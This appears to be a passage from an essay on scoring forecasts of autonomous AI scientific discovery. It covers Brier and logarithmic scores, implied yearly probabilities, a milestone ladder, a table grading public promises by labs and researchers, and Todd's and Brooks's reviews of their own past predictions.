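Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% and another 0.1% to something that then happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better for events that most people dismiss, such as a Nobel-level discovery next year. Its drawback is that a forecaster who said 0% would receive an infinite penalty, which the rest of their record could not offset.

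One question is only weak evidence of who forecasts well. If you trusted Ana and Ben equally beforehand, a "yes" should make you favour Ana by 3 to 1, because she gave it a 90% chance and Ben gave it 30%. A "no" should make you favour Ben by 7 to 1, because he gave it 70% and Ana gave it 10%. Smaller differences take far more questions to detect. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% beats one who always says 60% by an average Brier score of only 0.01. That gap becomes twice as large as its typical random error only after about 340 independent questions, which is more than anyone will have about autonomous discovery.

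### Scoring a 2050 forecast before 2050

If a forecaster gives a 50% chance by the end of 2050, we can start scoring the forecast sooner by working out what it implies for earlier years. To do this, we have to assume how the chance is spread over time.

The simplest assumption is a constant yearly rate. From the end of 2026 there are 24 years left, so after *t* years:

P(event by then) = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/24)

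That is about 2.8% a year and 11% by the end of 2030. But people who expect machines to keep improving should expect the yearly rate to rise. If the rate starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, the exponent *t*/24 becomes (*t*/24)², and the chance by the end of 2030 falls to about 2%. This is because the total by 2050 is fixed at 50%, so a rising rate moves probability from the early years to the late ones.

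| By the end of | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 11% | 2% |
| 2035 | 23% | 9% |
| 2040 | 33% | 21% |
| 2045 | 42% | 35% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |

If there has been no discovery by 2030, the constant-rate forecast will have a Brier score of 0.012 and the rising-rate forecast about 0.0004. Both scores are excellent, and four years without a discovery would provide almost no evidence about which forecast is right. A discovery by 2030 would provide much more evidence, and the scores would be 0.79 for the constant-rate forecast and 0.96 for the rising-rate forecast.

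Years without an event should still lower the forecast. With a constant rate, the chance of an event by 2050 falls from 50% to 44% if nothing has happened by 2030. With the rising rate, it falls only to 49%. So a forecaster who says 50% in 2026 and repeats it in 2030 may be stubborn, or may have expected a late start. To tell which, we have to ask in 2026 for the probability of an event by 2030.

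The Metaculus forecasts for the Nobel Prize had yet another shape, with an implied rate that falls over time. In July 2025 they gave a 25% chance by November 2029, 50% by June 2039 and 75% by 2081, whereas a constant rate with the same median would reach 75% in about 2053. The rate would fall like this if some forecasters expected a prize soon and others expected to wait a century. A scorer who assumed a constant or rising rate would have misrepresented the forecasts.

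### A ladder of milestones

Intermediate milestones bring evidence sooner. Each should be hard enough to matter and specific enough to resolve. The dates below are suggestions.

| Milestone | Date | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better research on AI itself | October 2027 | An autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda beats human-led model research with equal time and computing power |
| 2. Complete projects on a computer | End of 2027 | An agent's work satisfies the scientists who proposed the problems on at least 5 of the 15 in *Into the Unknown*, with people as graders |
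| 3. Recovery from failure in a laboratory | End of 2028 | A system works out why its physical experiment failed and designs one that succeeds, and an outside visitor confirms who did what |
| 4. Better choice of hypotheses | End of 2029 | An outside laboratory tests ideas from a machine and from specialists without knowing which is which, and clearly more of the machine's hold up |
| 5. A replicated discovery | End of 2030 | The example question, without its test of importance |
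| 6. Repeated discoveries | End of 2035 | One system makes three such discoveries in at least two fields |

The first milestone is an open forecast from *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) by the State of AI Report, an annual review whose writers grade their predictions a year later. The forecast requires equal time and computing power, so it includes the comparison with humans that ARIA's test lacks.

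Progress on the ladder is easy to overcount. A single improvement in language models could bring several milestones within reach together, and a shortage of robots could delay several together. The number of independent questions to which a set of correlated ones is equivalent is roughly:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

Six milestones with an average correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.5 independent milestones, so getting all six right is closer to winning one or two independent bets than six.

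Milestones say more about 2050 if forecasters state the connection in advance. Suppose Ana gives 50% to the 2050 goal and 40% to milestone 5, and says that reaching milestone 5 would raise the 2050 figure to 80%. The two cases have to average out to 50%, so missing the milestone must lower the figure to 30%:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

If Ana misses it and still says 50%, others can ask what else changed.

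Researchers have already used short-range questions to check long-range forecasters. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament about risks to humanity over the coming decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) did about equally well overall, so the near-term scores gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

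### Claims without probabilities

Most promises about autonomous discovery come without a number. Three habits keep the scoring fair.

Forecasters should copy the exact wording of a promise, with its date and source, when it is made. Lila's term "scientific superintelligence" has more than one meaning, so someone summarizing the promise from memory in 2030 could easily pick the wrong one.

An undated promise can't be scored, so it shouldn't be marked false. Periodic Labs has not made a superconductor that works above 200 kelvin, but it never said when it would. Anyone who adds a date is scoring a new question rather than the company's promise.

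The last step is to compare each promise with a simple baseline. For a discovery of Nobel quality, the constant-rate line above is good enough. It is arbitrary, but anyone who thinks 2030 is likely must then explain why the chance is well above 11%. For most other promises, the baseline can be that nothing changes.

The State of AI Report illustrates why both a baseline and a probability are useful. As of State of AI Report (2026), the series had graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Someone who had bet against each one coming true in full would have been right 36 times, slightly more often than the report. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because it chooses unlikely events. That is reasonable, because being right 48% of the time about events with a 20% chance would take skill. But readers can't check how unlikely the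 events were without stated probabilities.

One of those predictions was that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end, from hypothesis to paper, by the 2026 edition. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, written while the forecast was still open, explains that people may set the broad field and provide access to equipment, but may not supply the central idea. Strong evidence would be an independent reproduction, validation by experts, or acceptance by a serious journal or conference with the AI's role disclosed. The verdict in October 2026 was "partial". Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Co-Scientist had all reported discoveries, but people did not broadly agree that the discoveries were significant. The terms for human help were good, but there was no way to decide what counts as "meaningful". The example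 question leaves that decision to the 40 specialists.

| Promise | Due | What a scorer must add | Baseline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano: an AI scientist wins a Nobel Prize | 2050 | Limit on human help | 29%, from Manifold | Open |
| King: highly autonomous major discoveries, some of Nobel quality | 2050 | Thresholds for the seven criteria | 50% | Open |
| King: AI "almost certain" to become capable of Nobel-winning work | 2035 to 2075 | A test of capability | 76% by 2075 | Open |
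| London workshop: Level Three automation widespread | 2025 | Meaning of "widespread" | No change since 2020 | Overdue, but unscorable |
| London workshop: Level Four widespread | 2030 to 2035 | The same, and an agreed scale | No change since 2020 | Open |
| Rodriques: AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery | 2030 | Human help, evidence, judge | 11% | Open in the natural sciences |
| Clark: people and AI make a Nobel-level breakthrough | May 2027 | Field and judge | 1% | Arguably met by the Riemann proof |
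| FutureHouse: semi-autonomous AIs for research | November 2033 | Meaning of "semi-autonomous" | Tools as in 2023 | A reasonable version met in 2025 |
| State of AI Report: a meaningful end-to-end discovery | October 2026 | Judge of significance | No such discovery | Graded partial |
| Genesis Mission: double scientific productivity | November 2035 | Measure of output, starting figure | Earlier growth continues | Open |
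| Insilico: approval of rentosertib | September 2030 | Which regulator | Usual success rate after Phase 3 | Open, though not an autonomous discovery |
| Amazon: offer the Discovery Labs technology to others | 2027 | What counts as an offer | Not offered | Open, and not a discovery |
| Lila and Amazon: materials that work in Amazon's operations | None | Date, thresholds, outside judge | None in use | Unscorable |
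| Lila: scientific superintelligence | None | Date, tasks, human rivals | – | Unscorable |
| Periodic: a superconductor above 200 kelvin | None | Date and pressure | Record stays near 135 kelvin | Unscorable |
| Discovery Loop: better medicines and cheaper solar energy | None | Date and size of the improvement | None found | Unscorable |

Jack Clark's forecast is the hardest to score. Levent Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis within seven months of his talk, and few results rank higher. A strict reader could object that there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the forecast named no judge to settle the question.

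### Which way forecasters tend to be wrong

Two people have published detailed reviews of old forecasts, and their errors ran in opposite directions.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. By that rule, Clark's one year becomes one to three years, which puts the deadline between May 2027 and May 2029.

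Todd also scored his own forecasts. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on a programming test by the same date, and AI scored 53% a year before that. Of his five formal forecasts, three outcomes fell within his stated range, and in the other two AI progressed faster than he forecast. Only his revenue forecast may turn out too optimistic.

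Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years after the survey. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, a member of the same panel, gave a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If the question resolves "yes", Todd's forecast will get a Brier score of 0.86 and a logarithmic score of 2.66, far worse than a forecast of 50% would get.

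Todd traces the errors in his early forecasts to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread benchmark scores. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can precede a sudden rise. Anyone forecasting from the agents' zero valid papers in *Into the Unknown* could make the same mistake.

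In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviews predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight that he made on 1 January 2018. He has never changed their wording, and plans to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought him very pessimistic in 2018, but he now judges that the predictions held up well and were "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have since paused their flights.

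Brooks uses two kinds of date, "no earlier than" and "by". A "no earlier than" prediction can be right and still far off. In a summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them correct in 2032 and 2036, because nobody will have arrived sooner. A forecaster who gives both an early and a late date, or a probability for each of several years, can't have such a miss scored as correct.

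Brooks also has a category for events that seem to have happened but depended on hidden human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. At some of them the cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked junctions. Other workers earn about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant cars that really drove themselves. He now counts Waymo's service as driverless for that prediction. The change is fair because it makes the event easier to achieve and so makes his own prediction easier to refute. Autonomous laboratories need the same scrutiny, since a press release may not mention a student who fixes a robot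 from bed.

Both men graded themselves, and neither chose questions at random. Todd looked mainly at software and revenue during a period of rapid progress, and Brooks mainly at machines that have to work in streets, homes and space, where accidents, regulators and changes of plan cause delays. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned an older, broader review from Bryce Space and Technology. That review, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that long-range technology forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late.

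The same correction therefore does not suit every date. A proof or an improvement to an AI model resembles the cases in which Todd found people's forecasts too slow. A superconductor or a medicine has a software part like Todd's cases and a physical part like Brooks's, and a forecaster should estimate the two separately. Suppose someone expects an AI system to identify a new drug target in 2029. If approval follows nearly eleven years later, as Insilico plans for rentosertib, it comes around 2040. If the system identifies the target two years earlier, approval comes around 2038, and one failed trial could use up the whole gain.
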